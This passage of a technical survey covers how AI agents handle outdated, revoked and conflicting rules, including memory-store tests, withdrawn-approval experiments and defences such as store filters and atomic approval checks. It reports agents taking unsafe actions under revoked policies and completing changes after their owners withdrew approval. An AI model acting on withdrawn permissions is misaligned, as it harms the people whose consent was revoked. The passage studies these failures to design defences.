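GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in every field on its own. When given one outdated document, it still changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Ahmed and colleagues do not say which prompt produced that figure, but it was most likely the one with the follow instruction, since they report the figure among that prompt's results.

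| Field | Qwen 7B, neutral | Qwen 7B, told to follow | Llama 8B, neutral | Llama 8B, told to follow | GPT-5.5, probably told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 37% | 75% | 30% | 66% | 89% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% | 26% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% | 11% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% | 13% |

The table shows the share of correct answers lost. GPT-5.5's figures outside medicine are each based on only 15 to 46 questions, but they are low enough to suggest that medicine is the exception for that model.

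If GPT-5.5 did receive the follow instruction, it did what the prompt told it to do, and the result would be weak evidence of whether it could tell that the old advice was out of date. The instruction is realistic, though, because operators often tell a model to prefer retrieved documents to its memory in case its memory is out of date. Under that instruction, the model is supposed to ignore its memory even when its memory is more current than the documents. The neutral prompt is the better test of judgment, and with it the two small models kept about two-thirds of their correct medical answers.

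A model's memory is also least reliable when a rule has just changed. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on medical reversals that were settled years ago and on recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the older reversals and 87% on the recent ones, and GPT-4o scored 100% and 76%. The recent questions may be harder, but a drop is also expected if the models' training stopped before the change or soon after it. An index is also most likely to be out of date just after a change.

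Asking the two small models directly whether a document was current did not help much. Llama 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen 7B called 76 of the outdated ones "uncertain" and only one "superseded". When Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen in a separate prompt to follow the documents, it still failed on 36 of the 49 questions where it had earlier been uncertain about the source. An operator can't assume that a model's uncertainty about a document will carry over into its next task.

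### Telling the model when the rule ended

In those experiments, the current and outdated documents recommended different things. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources gave the date when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document twice, with the same question and the same two possible answers. The only difference was the date of the question, which fell before the change in one prompt and after it in the other. They measured

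G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

where R is the share of questions for which the model chose the old answer. A model that always follows the old advice while it holds and never afterwards has a G of 1. If the date makes no difference to its answers, G is 0.

When given only the dates, the models barely adapted. G was 0.12 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.14 for Llama 3.1 70B, and lower for the two small models. Ahmed and colleagues then added the date on which the advice stopped applying. Qwen 72B made all 50 required switches, whether the end date appeared in a sentence or a small table. Llama 70B made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The small models improved too, but neither scored above 0.42.

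The low scores are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. A document's age alone does not show whether it still applies. The test did not give the models several versions to compare, which they need under the fourth view, so they could do well only by remembering the change and trusting that memory over the page.

The high scores, though, are good evidence for storing valid time. A large model that reads "this advice applied until March 2021" can work out that it doesn't apply in 2024. To check that the answer depended on the date, Ahmed and colleagues copied a large model's internal state at the question's date from one prompt into another. The answer shifted about as much as if they had changed the date itself. Copying the state at the document's date had almost no effect. They tried this only on questions where the model already switched its answer correctly, up to 20 per model.

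They also tried ranking recent documents higher, so that fewer old ones would reach the model. When each question had one current and two outdated documents, all correctly dated, this reduced the losses by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Both models still lost more than half of the answers they had known. The gains nearly vanished without dates, and wrong dates made the ranking worse than plain similarity search.

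### Changes that nobody states

Sometimes no document announces a change, and the reader has to infer it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of inference with 400 scenarios about the users of a personal assistant. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. The later message doesn't refer to cycling, but an assistant that then recommends a bike route has failed to infer that the user can't cycle for now. Chao and colleagues buried the two conversations in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens.

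Each scenario comes with three kinds of question. The direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The loaded question presupposes the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request for help planning this week's commute. Half of the table covers changes to the same fact, such as a new home in another city, and the other half covers knock-on effects like the broken leg.

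| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Loaded | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2%, the best of the ordinary language models. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% and passed only 2% of the loaded questions. The gap between Gemini's direct and loaded scores matters a lot for agents, because people who rely on an outdated rule usually build it into the request. An employee is more likely to write "book the $190 room, it's under the $200 limit" than to ask whether $200 is still the limit.

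CUPMEM is a memory system that Chao and colleagues built. When a message arrives, a language model identifies the stored facts that the message affects, directly or indirectly, and marks them as stale, replaced or unknown. The system then answers only from facts that are still active. CUPMEM runs on GPT-4o mini, which scored 8.7% without the memory system and 68.0% with it. However, CUPMEM did much worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, and its designers also wrote the test.

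The result doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute. A model made the judgments in CUPMEM, but it made them when the information arrived and stored them as a status. Other memory systems that use the same small model did poorly, with Zep scoring 6.0% and Mem0 8.3%. In LightMem, the best of the existing systems, the new information reached the model for 77.5% of the direct and loaded questions. But when that information first arrived and LightMem found the old memory affected by it, the system judged that the memory needed an update only 3.3% of the time.

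Some of the scenarios have debatable answers. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who has got used to living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that the dry heat has driven indoors. The assistant is supposed to infer that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday. The scenarios are also closer to implied repeal than to most policy updates, because issuers tend to announce changes to rules. A fair comparison would be the Oslo memo, which a later policy displaced without mentioning it.

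### Questions about amended customs rules

Official rules are a harder test than Wikipedia in one respect, because an old version stays correct for its own period. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. They tested nine models from memory, with search results, and with the documents each question was based on. GPT-5.2 had the best average, 68.5%, when it received those documents.

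| Task for GPT-5.2 | From memory | With search results | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named document | 42% | 88% | 87% |
| Find the value in force on a stated date | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Work out the date first, then find the value | 11% | 32% | 60% |
| Answer correctly despite a misleading introduction | 2% | 22% | 27% |

GPT-5.2 read single documents well, even though they mix Bangla and English and are full of tariff tables, which suggests that language doesn't explain the low scores. Its accuracy fell when it had to choose among versions, and fell again when the question gave the date indirectly, as in "three years later". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better on that task, with 68%.

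The last row is the most worrying. It covers 116 questions whose prompts included a confident statement based on the wrong version, as might happen when a user pastes an old rule into a request. No model got more than 28% right, even with the governing text in the same prompt. In the search setting, Sobhani and colleagues placed the official clauses above the misleading statement, but the models mostly followed the statement. Under the strict scoring, an answer with the right duty rate but the wrong start date can get no credit, so a customs broker might judge some answers less harshly. Still, the result agrees with STALE's results on loaded questions, and the models here include much stronger ones than Llama 8B.

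Search causes part of the problem. GPT-5.2 put a series of amendments in the right order 66% of the time when given the full documents, but 31% of the time when given search results, which often left out one of the amendments. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 search methods on 1,730 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Many questions compare something across two periods, such as privacy law before and after a new regulation. The top ten results covered 71.4% of the required periods with the best method and 32.8% with keyword search. *TEMPO* tested only search, not whether a model can tell old sources from new ones.

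### Two documents side by side

The best evidence that models can tell when a source is out of date comes from the part of Shah and colleagues' test in which the models had no index of replacements. Each model received the titles, dates and abstracts of two internet standards and checked an answer that cited the older one. Shah and colleagues had removed from the abstracts every sentence that announced the replacement or named the other document.

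| Model | Replaced documents caught, of 48 | Caught when the titles differed, of 15 | False alarms on updated documents, of 48 | False alarms on earlier dates, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The last two columns cover the controls, in which the older standard was the right one to cite. The models almost always accepted it for dates before its replacement existed, so they were not just rejecting anything old. They did worse on standards that a later one had updated but not replaced, and GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected one in six of those.

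The models seem to have relied heavily on similarity between titles. In 33 of the 48 pairs the two titles were nearly identical, and the models identified most of those replacements. Every false alarm on an updated standard also came from a pair with nearly identical titles. Title similarity is a sensible cue in the RFC series, where a new document with the same title as an old one usually does replace it. It would be less useful in a company where the old hotel limit is in "Travel notice 14" and the new one is in "Changes to expenses from April". The models may also have learned some of these replacements in training, since the standards and their index have been public for years. A few of the false alarms are defensible. One involved a standard that introduces a new version of a protocol but that the publisher classes as an update.

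GPT-5.5 caught nearly every standard that had been replaced, but a single old document made it abandon most of its correct medical answers. Differences between the tasks explain most of this contrast. For the standards, GPT-5.5 was given the newer text and asked to check an answer. For the medical advice, it had only the old text and had probably been told to follow it. The same model can therefore seem reliable or very unreliable depending on the prompt and the search results.

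### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments tests the situation the two sides disagree about, in which a strong model does ordinary work with a mix of current and outdated documents. Many of the results come from small models that few operators would now choose for an agent. GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in these studies, dates from April 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The improvement from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, and the gap between small and large models when they were given an end date, suggest that newer models would do better, but don't show how much better.

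The prompts also tend to warn the model that sources conflict. The prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tells the model that several documents will report conflicting values, and that it should ignore those that a later document has superseded. Doing well after such a warning shows that a model can pick the right version, but not that it would notice the conflict without one, for example while approving an expense claim.

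A better experiment would combine Ahmed and colleagues' design with that of Shah and colleagues. It would use a routine task with no warning of that kind, where the agent approves hotel bills from before and after a change in the limit, for example. The researchers would separately vary whether the agent's search returns the newer notice and whether the old notice carries an end date.

| What the agent has | Result that would support letting the model judge | Result that would support keeping records |
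|---|---|---|
| Both notices, no end date | As accurate as with an end date | Clearly less accurate than with an end date |
| Both notices, with an end date | No improvement | Most of the remaining errors disappear |
| Old notice only, no end date | The agent looks for a newer notice or says it cannot confirm the limit | The agent applies the old limit |
| Old notice only, with an end date | The agent did as well without the end date | The agent stops only because of the end date |

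The test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If a model makes no errors on n questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Qwen 72B answered all 50 questions correctly, so its error rate could be as high as 6%. To show that a model errs less than once in a thousand cases, researchers would need it to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake. An operator might accept a weaker guarantee for a question about a hotel limit, but an agent that gives medical advice or deletes records would need the stronger one. No result so far comes close to it, with or without end dates.

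## Does marking a rule as revoked stop an agent from acting on it?

Many agent memory stores use soft revocation, which means they mark an old fact as invalid but keep it. The mark protects the agent only if some software reads it before the agent acts. If that software filters out revoked rules before they reach the model, the model doesn't have to detect them.

### Five memory stores and a revoked policy

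*Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested whether anything stops an agent from acting on a revoked rule. The researchers loaded an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it into five memory stores: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0 and two open-source tools, LangMem and Cognee. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy let staff send personal data to outside vendors. In each trial, the researchers asked the store an ordinary question and gave the text of the returned records to one of nine models, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for 810 trials per store.

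The policies were loaded in two ways. The direct mode wrote both records in the store's own format and, where the format allowed it, marked the old one as revoked. The indirect mode supplied prose stating that the new policy replaced the old one, so the store had to infer the revocation. The stores failed in three ways.

| Failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| The store never records the revocation | Given prose, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee kept both policies and marked none of the nine old ones |
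| The store records it but hides it from the application | Zep marked six of the nine, but its replies leave out the mark |
| The mark is visible, but the search ignores it | Graphiti by default, and Mem0 with its usual filter switched off |

In the direct mode, Graphiti and the unfiltered Mem0 returned both policies every time and ranked the revoked one first. Agents then took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with Mem0. The researchers suggest the old policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute, such as "must be blocked" where the new ones used "are monitored".

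The paper's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is slightly too strong. Mem0, with its default settings, withheld the old policy whenever the record carried an expiry mark, and LangMem and Cognee deleted the policy in the direct mode. But none of the five systems reliably handled a revocation announced in prose, as most real ones are.

The results are also weak evidence of the models' judgment, because the models received only the text of the two policies, with no dates or status to show which one was current. The rate of unsafe choices ranged from 15% of trials for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%. In five scenarios the prompt forbade the unsafe action, but agents still took it in 12.9% of trials. Most of those cases came from one scenario, in which the revoked policy told staff to delete all backups after a suspected breach.

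### Why the filter belongs before the model

The researchers compared several defences on the two stores that returned the revoked policy.

| Defence | How it works | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model receives everything the store returns | 43.1% |
| Prompt rule | An instruction tells the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | Software blocks a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
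| Store filter | The search leaves out records marked as revoked | 0% |
| Guard at reading | Software checks the returned records and withholds revoked ones | 0% |

The prompt rule did little because the model still couldn't tell which policy was superseded. The output filter missed many unsafe actions even though the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which an operator would not normally have available. The store filter had no failures in 1,620 trials, which is good evidence that it works when revoked policies are marked, although the trials cover only nine scenarios.

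The guard is meant for stores that an application cannot filter. It first withholds any record with a visible revocation mark. Among the rest, it looks for two records on the same subject that contradict each other, for example because their numbers differ or only one contains a "not", and withholds the older. If it cannot determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version guessed which record was older from the order of the search results. On a store that gave no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

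The guard is much weaker when it has to find contradictions by itself. With Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, because Zep splits a policy across several records and revokes only some of them. With Cognee, unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53. Across the indirect tests, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records. Operators who can choose a store should therefore choose one that exposes each record's status, and use contradiction checks only as a backup.

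### When the agent records its own decision

A filter removes the revoked rule but not the conclusions that an agent has already drawn from it. In a further test on Graphiti, agents that had taken the unsafe action wrote their decision back to the store, and a new agent then received a related task with the store filter switched on. When the researchers saved the decision as an explicit record, the new agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and by the third such task the rate was 83.1%. The filter let the decision through because it was a new record with no revocation mark.

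Graphiti's usual process for taking in text discarded most of these notes, and the first figure was then only 7.5%. But the note survived as a current record in 22 runs, and the next agent followed it in 19 of them. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions in the same memory is closer to the worse case.

Asking a second agent to review the first does not solve the problem if both read the same store. In 96.3% of the runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too, although it had its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal. Without the first agent's note in the store, the figure was 81.7%. Some of this agreement would have happened anyway, because the same model played both roles and models tended to repeat their choice in a given scenario. Filtering what every agent read eliminated their unsafe actions.

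The researchers also gave agents simulated tools, such as a command line and a network connection. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs without a defence and in 2.2% with the store filter. A guardrail that blocked dangerous commands left the rate at 17.2%. It blocked a command in only nine of 360 runs, because most of what the revoked policy permitted did not match the guardrail's list of dangerous commands.

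### A permission withdrawn in mid-task

Even a perfect filter shows only what was in force when the agent ran the search. Suppose an agent reads a customer's permission to delete an account at 10:00 and spends five minutes listing the files. The customer withdraws the permission at 10:03, and the agent deletes the account at 10:05. The deletion is unauthorised, even though the search returned the right record and the agent understood it.

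Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. MITRE D3FEND's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* defines it as a flaw in which a program checks something, but a later change invalidates the result before the program relies on it. Agents are prone to this because they plan, call other tools and wait for people between checking and acting. Of 66 agent tasks in *Mind the Gap* (2025), 56 were potentially vulnerable. The paper's defences, which included monitoring for changes and merging the check and the action into one tool, lowered the share of completed runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a very short gap, in which a web page changes after an agent has picked a button but before it clicks.

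*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about now-fixed flaws in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, if someone rewrote a script after an OpenClaw user approved it, the new version could still run. In the other 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Santos-Grueiro chose the advisories for this kind of flaw, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they show that the flaw occurs in real products but not how often.

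Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The prompt permitted the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The agent got either no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authorisation.

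| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other requests. The first column makes the models look worse than they are, since in 22 of the 36 cases no tool could have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have seen the change by rereading the record. GPT still went ahead in eight of those cases and Sonnet in nine.

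The strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice, but a status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in that column, no notice could arrive in time because the model had sent the change together with the preparatory step.

Ordinary agent benchmarks can fail to detect when an agent acts on a revoked permission. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench and withdrew it just before the agent changed the customer's data. The agents made 13 unauthorised changes, and the official scorer gave all of them full marks because it checks only the final database.

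### Checking at the moment of action

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check the approval in the same indivisible step, because the owner could withdraw approval between an earlier check and the change. In a test with separate approval and ticket services, a last-minute check by the agent's software caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but missed all 15 that the owner withdrew immediately after the check. A system called CommitGate, which uses the indivisible check, blocked the change in both cases.

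| What to check again | Question at the moment of action | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Is the policy that allowed this still in force? | OpenClaw ran a queued action after the policy had become stricter |
| Permission | Is the approval still live? | Jenkins, a tool for building software, rebuilt a script after its approval had been revoked |
| Scope | Does the approval cover this target? | An approved file transfer ran on a different machine |
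| Arguments | Are these the exact details that someone approved? | Approval of one command also let it run with other arguments |
| Underlying facts | Is the thing approved still the same? | An approved script had new contents |

A single approval has to pass every check. Suppose a manager approves a refund on version 7 of a ticket. The customer then adds details, which creates version 8, and the manager approves that too but later withdraws the second approval. If the software separately checks whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches the current version, the refund passes both checks. But the live approval is for version 7 and the one for version 8 has been withdrawn, so nothing authorises the refund. If another approval passes every check, withdrawing one need not stop the refund.

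An agent can continue its task after a refusal. In one test, coding agents fixed a bug and published the result after the owner had silently withdrawn approval to publish to the live system. Without an approval check, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs. With the check, they never did, and in 11 runs they instead published to a test system they had separate approval to use. The instructions had mentioned this fallback, so the agents didn't have to think of it themselves.

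Santos-Grueiro also gives computer-checked proofs that the design never lets an unauthorised change through, as long as the policy lists every fact that matters and every change passes through the check. If an operator leaves a second route to the database open, or forgets to list the spending limit, the design doesn't cover that gap.

### What the extra check costs

CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program that performed the same checks. That difference excludes the time the checks themselves take. In one run on a desktop computer, the simpler program typically took about 5 milliseconds to check the approval and 26 to issue a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact change. An operator who starts with no checks can therefore expect them to add tens of milliseconds when two services are involved, which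 is little for an agent that spends seconds on each step.

The reservation is necessary because the ticket service cannot freeze the approval service's records while it writes. But a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval, so there is again a short period when a change can go through on a withdrawn approval. Shorter reservations reduce this period but cause more legitimate changes to fail. With 16 programs working on separate tickets, about 95% of changes went through when reservations lasted 0.1 seconds, and nearly all did at 0.3 seconds.

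Refusing legitimate work can cause problems beyond the delay. If an approval names the version of a whole record, editing any field cancels the approval, even if that field is irrelevant to the action. When 16 programs tried to change the same ticket at once, one succeeded and the other 15 needed new approvals. Tying each approval only to the facts it depends on avoids some of these refusals.

People also have to answer the requests for new approval. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces these requests by recording what each approval depends on. Suppose a user approves flights for two passengers at up to $100 each, then changes one passenger's date, which raises that fare to $120. The software keeps the other passenger's approval and asks only about the extra $20. Three models each attempted 164 airline and retail tasks, and the method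 cut the number of attempts with an unsafe change from 75 to 8 out of 492.

The designers built a second test from recorded actions and let the software ask up to four questions per case. The result was safe and correct in 25% of cases when the software reused old approvals, 37.5% when it cancelled all approvals after any change, and 91.7% when it cancelled only the affected ones. The question limit accounts for much of the gap between the last two methods, since cancelling everything reached 79.2% with 16 questions.

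### Finding conclusions that rest on a revoked rule

An agent's notes, plans and summaries can depend on a rule that they do not mention. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software library that passes a security check partly because a signing key is valid. Weeks later, someone revokes the key. The revocation notice names only the key and the agent's note names only the library, so a search for the library finds the note, which was true when the agent wrote it, but not the notice.

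When the agent reaches a verdict, the Tether system records what that verdict depends on, while the information is still in view. Whenever the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows the recorded links. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the code shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which withdrew a belief when its justification failed.

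In simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had failed because of a dependency. Agents with Tether published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Throwing out every earlier verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. That cruder method may be good enough for an operator with few documents and rare revocations.

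Tether depends on complete links. When a dependency came up in a different conversation from the verdict, the model that writes the records sometimes missed it, and the share of bad items published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Agents published 1 of the 370 bad items with complete links and 40 of the 81 with a missing link. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of n links is intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so with 5% of links missing, a chain of four is intact 81% of the time. In *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), which describes a similar system, deleting 1% of the links produced a leakage rate of 17.7%. A log of everything the agent read can't fully replace the links because, as *MemShift* (2026) notes, it only approximates what a conclusion depended on.

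Once software has found the items that depend on a revoked rule, it should handle different types differently. *MemTX* (2026) revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them from valid sources, and logs a reversal for actions that can be undone. A refund that has already reached a customer may not be reversible, so the system records it for a person to handle.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. If a hotel sells out, the note that it had rooms is superseded, a recommendation based on that note needs verification, and a booking decision based on the recommendation becomes historical only. Wrong answers fell from 11 to 3 in 300 when these links were followed, but the difference could be due to chance. The designers supplied the links, so the test did not cover identifying them, which is the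 hardest part.

The order of repair also matters, because a request that arrives during an update may read the revised fact along with an old summary or plan (*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, 2026). *MEMOREPAIR* avoids this by first withdrawing all the affected items, then adding replacements only after they pass a check.

An agent that resumes work after a pause has a similar problem with its saved notes. Restoring them all brings back outdated rules, but starting afresh loses everything that still applies. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the notes with what changed during the pause and restores only those that are still valid. In one test, it kept at least 92.6% of the valid information and rejected more than 98% of the invalid. It gave no consistent benefit when later messages explicitly replaced earlier ones. When the agent had to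 infer the changes, it improved accuracy by 18 to 28 percentage points over the best of the methods that use fewer tokens, but used about 2.3 times as many.

### Work the agent has already handed on

Revocation is hardest to enforce when the agent has passed work to other agents or services. Suppose an agent reserves rooms through a travel service and queues the payment, and the company then withdraws the agent's permission. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the obvious responses may not stop the payment.

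| Response | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | The service received or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way finishes |
| Revoke the access token | The service no longer accepts that token | Jobs it has already accepted, or tokens derived from it, go ahead |
| End the agent's process | One program has stopped | Queued payments and other agents continue |

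Zhu and Wang's protocol first blocks new work under the old permission. Each service that can make a lasting change must then refuse actions that rely on that permission and account for messages still in transit. If a service can't confirm that it has done this, the result is "indeterminate", and the operator should not assume that the work has stopped. In a small set of simulated runs, a scheduled action still went through when it was only cancelled or when the protocol blocked only new work, but it failed when the service refused it.

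The operator also has to decide which agents should stop. *VERA* (2026) treats delegation as a graph G, in which each link is a permission that one party gave another. If reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a valid source of authority, withdrawing link e should stop

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

meaning the agents that had authority before and have none without that link. A payments agent that also works for another department keeps running, while an agent at a partner company whose only authority came through e has to stop. Stopping everything downstream would wrongly halt the payments agent, and checking only the company's own list of agents would miss the partner's. The formula assumes that one valid chain of permission is enough, so it does not fit a policy that requires two people to approve.

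If the payments agent is left running, the service still has to deal with the hotel payment in its queue. The other department's permission covers only that department's payments, so each job needs a record of the permission it runs under. The service can then refuse the hotel payment and let the rest through.

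## When authorities conflict

Software can withhold a revoked rule if someone has marked it as revoked. That doesn't help when two bodies have issued conflicting rules and nobody has withdrawn either. The agent then has to work out which rule governs, or recognise that it can't and pass the decision to someone who can.

### Real and apparent conflicts

Two rules conflict in a case only if both are in force on the date that matters, both cover the case, and nobody can follow both. Many pairs that look contradictory fail one of these conditions.

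| What differs | Example | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A 30-day and a 60-day returns policy | When the customer bought the coat |
| Place | Registration deadlines in Michigan and Ohio | Where the voter lives |
| Person | Hotel limits of $150 for staff and $250 for directors | Who stayed at the hotel |
| Version | Two descriptions of a feature in Node.js | Which version the user runs |

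In all four cases, one more fact settles the question. An agent should therefore collect the facts of the case before it compares the sources, and ask the user for any that are missing.

Whether two limits conflict in practice also depends on the task. A traveller can comply with both a $150 and a $180 limit by booking a room for $140, but an agent that has to approve or reject a $170 bill must choose which limit to apply.

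### Higher, later and more specific

Lawyers have three traditional rules for resolving real conflicts. A higher source prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), as a constitution does over a statute. A later source prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a more specific source over a more general one (*lex specialis*).

When sources conflict, the one from the higher-ranking body normally prevails. A branch manager's memo can't override a head-office policy by being newer or more detailed, unless head office has let branches set their own limits. But rank counts only where the higher body has power over the subject. If the law puts a town council in charge of parking rules, a national ministry's view of those rules has no force, even though the ministry ranks above the council.

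When two rules have equal rank, the other two tests can give opposite answers, as they did in *Morton v. Mancari*, a 1974 US Supreme Court case. A 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 law banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. Employees who were not Native American argued that the newer law had ended the preference. The court kept the preference because a general law does not normally displace an older specific one unless the legislature clearly meant it to. Congress had also passed new preferences of the same kind three months after the 1972 law, so it was unlikely to have meant to abolish the old one.

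One argument for giving the specific law priority is that both laws then still apply to some cases. The general law covers every case that the specific law covers, and others besides. If the general law took priority, the specific law would never apply, whereas the general law still governs those other cases when the specific law takes priority.

The argument is weaker inside a company, because courts presume that a legislature knows its earlier laws, whereas a finance department may have forgotten a memo from 2019. If the finance department issued both the memo that lets staff in Oslo spend $220 a night and the 2026 policy, which one applies depends on the policy's wording.

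| Wording of the 2026 policy | Limit in Oslo | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The hotel limit is $180 a night." | $220 | The memo survives as an exception |
| "The hotel limit is $180 a night unless your office has its own." | $220 | The policy expressly keeps exceptions |
| "There is one limit for all offices, $180 a night." | $180 | The policy rules out exceptions |
| "The limit for all hotel stays is $180 a night." | Unclear | "All" may or may not include Oslo |

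Specificity can't resolve a conflict between two rules that overlap when neither covers every case the other does. Suppose another rule allows $250 for conference hotels anywhere, and an employee attends a conference in Oslo. The Oslo memo is more specific about the place, and the conference rule is more specific about the purpose. The later rule may then prevail, but if both have the same issuer and date, none of the three tests resolves the conflict and someone has to decide.

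### Which sources models prefer

A model that has not received such rules still tends to favour some sources over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured this in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events, so that no model could already know the answers. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to a different invented source, such as a government registry or a social media user, and asked a multiple-choice question about the detail. They then compared the probability of each answer with and without the sources.

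The models' rankings were very similar. Eleven of the 13 preferred institutions (governments and newspapers) to individuals (named people and social media users), and the combined ranking put governments first, then newspapers, then individuals. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

When a table from social media appeared twice, under two different users, all 13 models reversed their ranking and preferred it to the government's table. The models did the same when both copies came from one user, although only a second user might count as extra evidence. The average shift toward the social media table was 34 percentage points with two users and 30 with one. When the researchers put both users' names above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table.

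This is a problem for agents because an old rule has had more time to be copied. The $200 hotel limit may appear in the original notice, a guide for new employees and a dozen emails, while the $150 limit appears once. Software can reduce the effect by merging passages that make the same claim and listing their sources above one copy. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder with real documents than with identical tables.

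Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore mere repetition helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by 78% for conflicts between governments and social media users. All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025 and had to answer without reasoning step by step, so current models may resist repetition better.

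### Credibility and authority

Ranking governments above individuals is a reasonable starting point for checking a date of birth, but a poor way to find the rule that governs a case. A national tax office is more credible than most companies, but it has no power to set a company's limit on hotel spending. If an agent needs consent to delete an account, the right source is the account holder, even if that person is anonymous.

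Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the ranking they found, and write that no ranking is perfect in every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines, although Oppenheimer was an individual and *Pravda* an institution.

Oppenheimer's advantage was expertise, which helps with questions of fact but does not give anyone the power to make rules. A paediatrician may know far more than a state legislator about which vaccines schools should require, but the state's list determines whether a child can enrol. The issuer field of a source record therefore includes what the issuer has power over, which a single trust score would not show.

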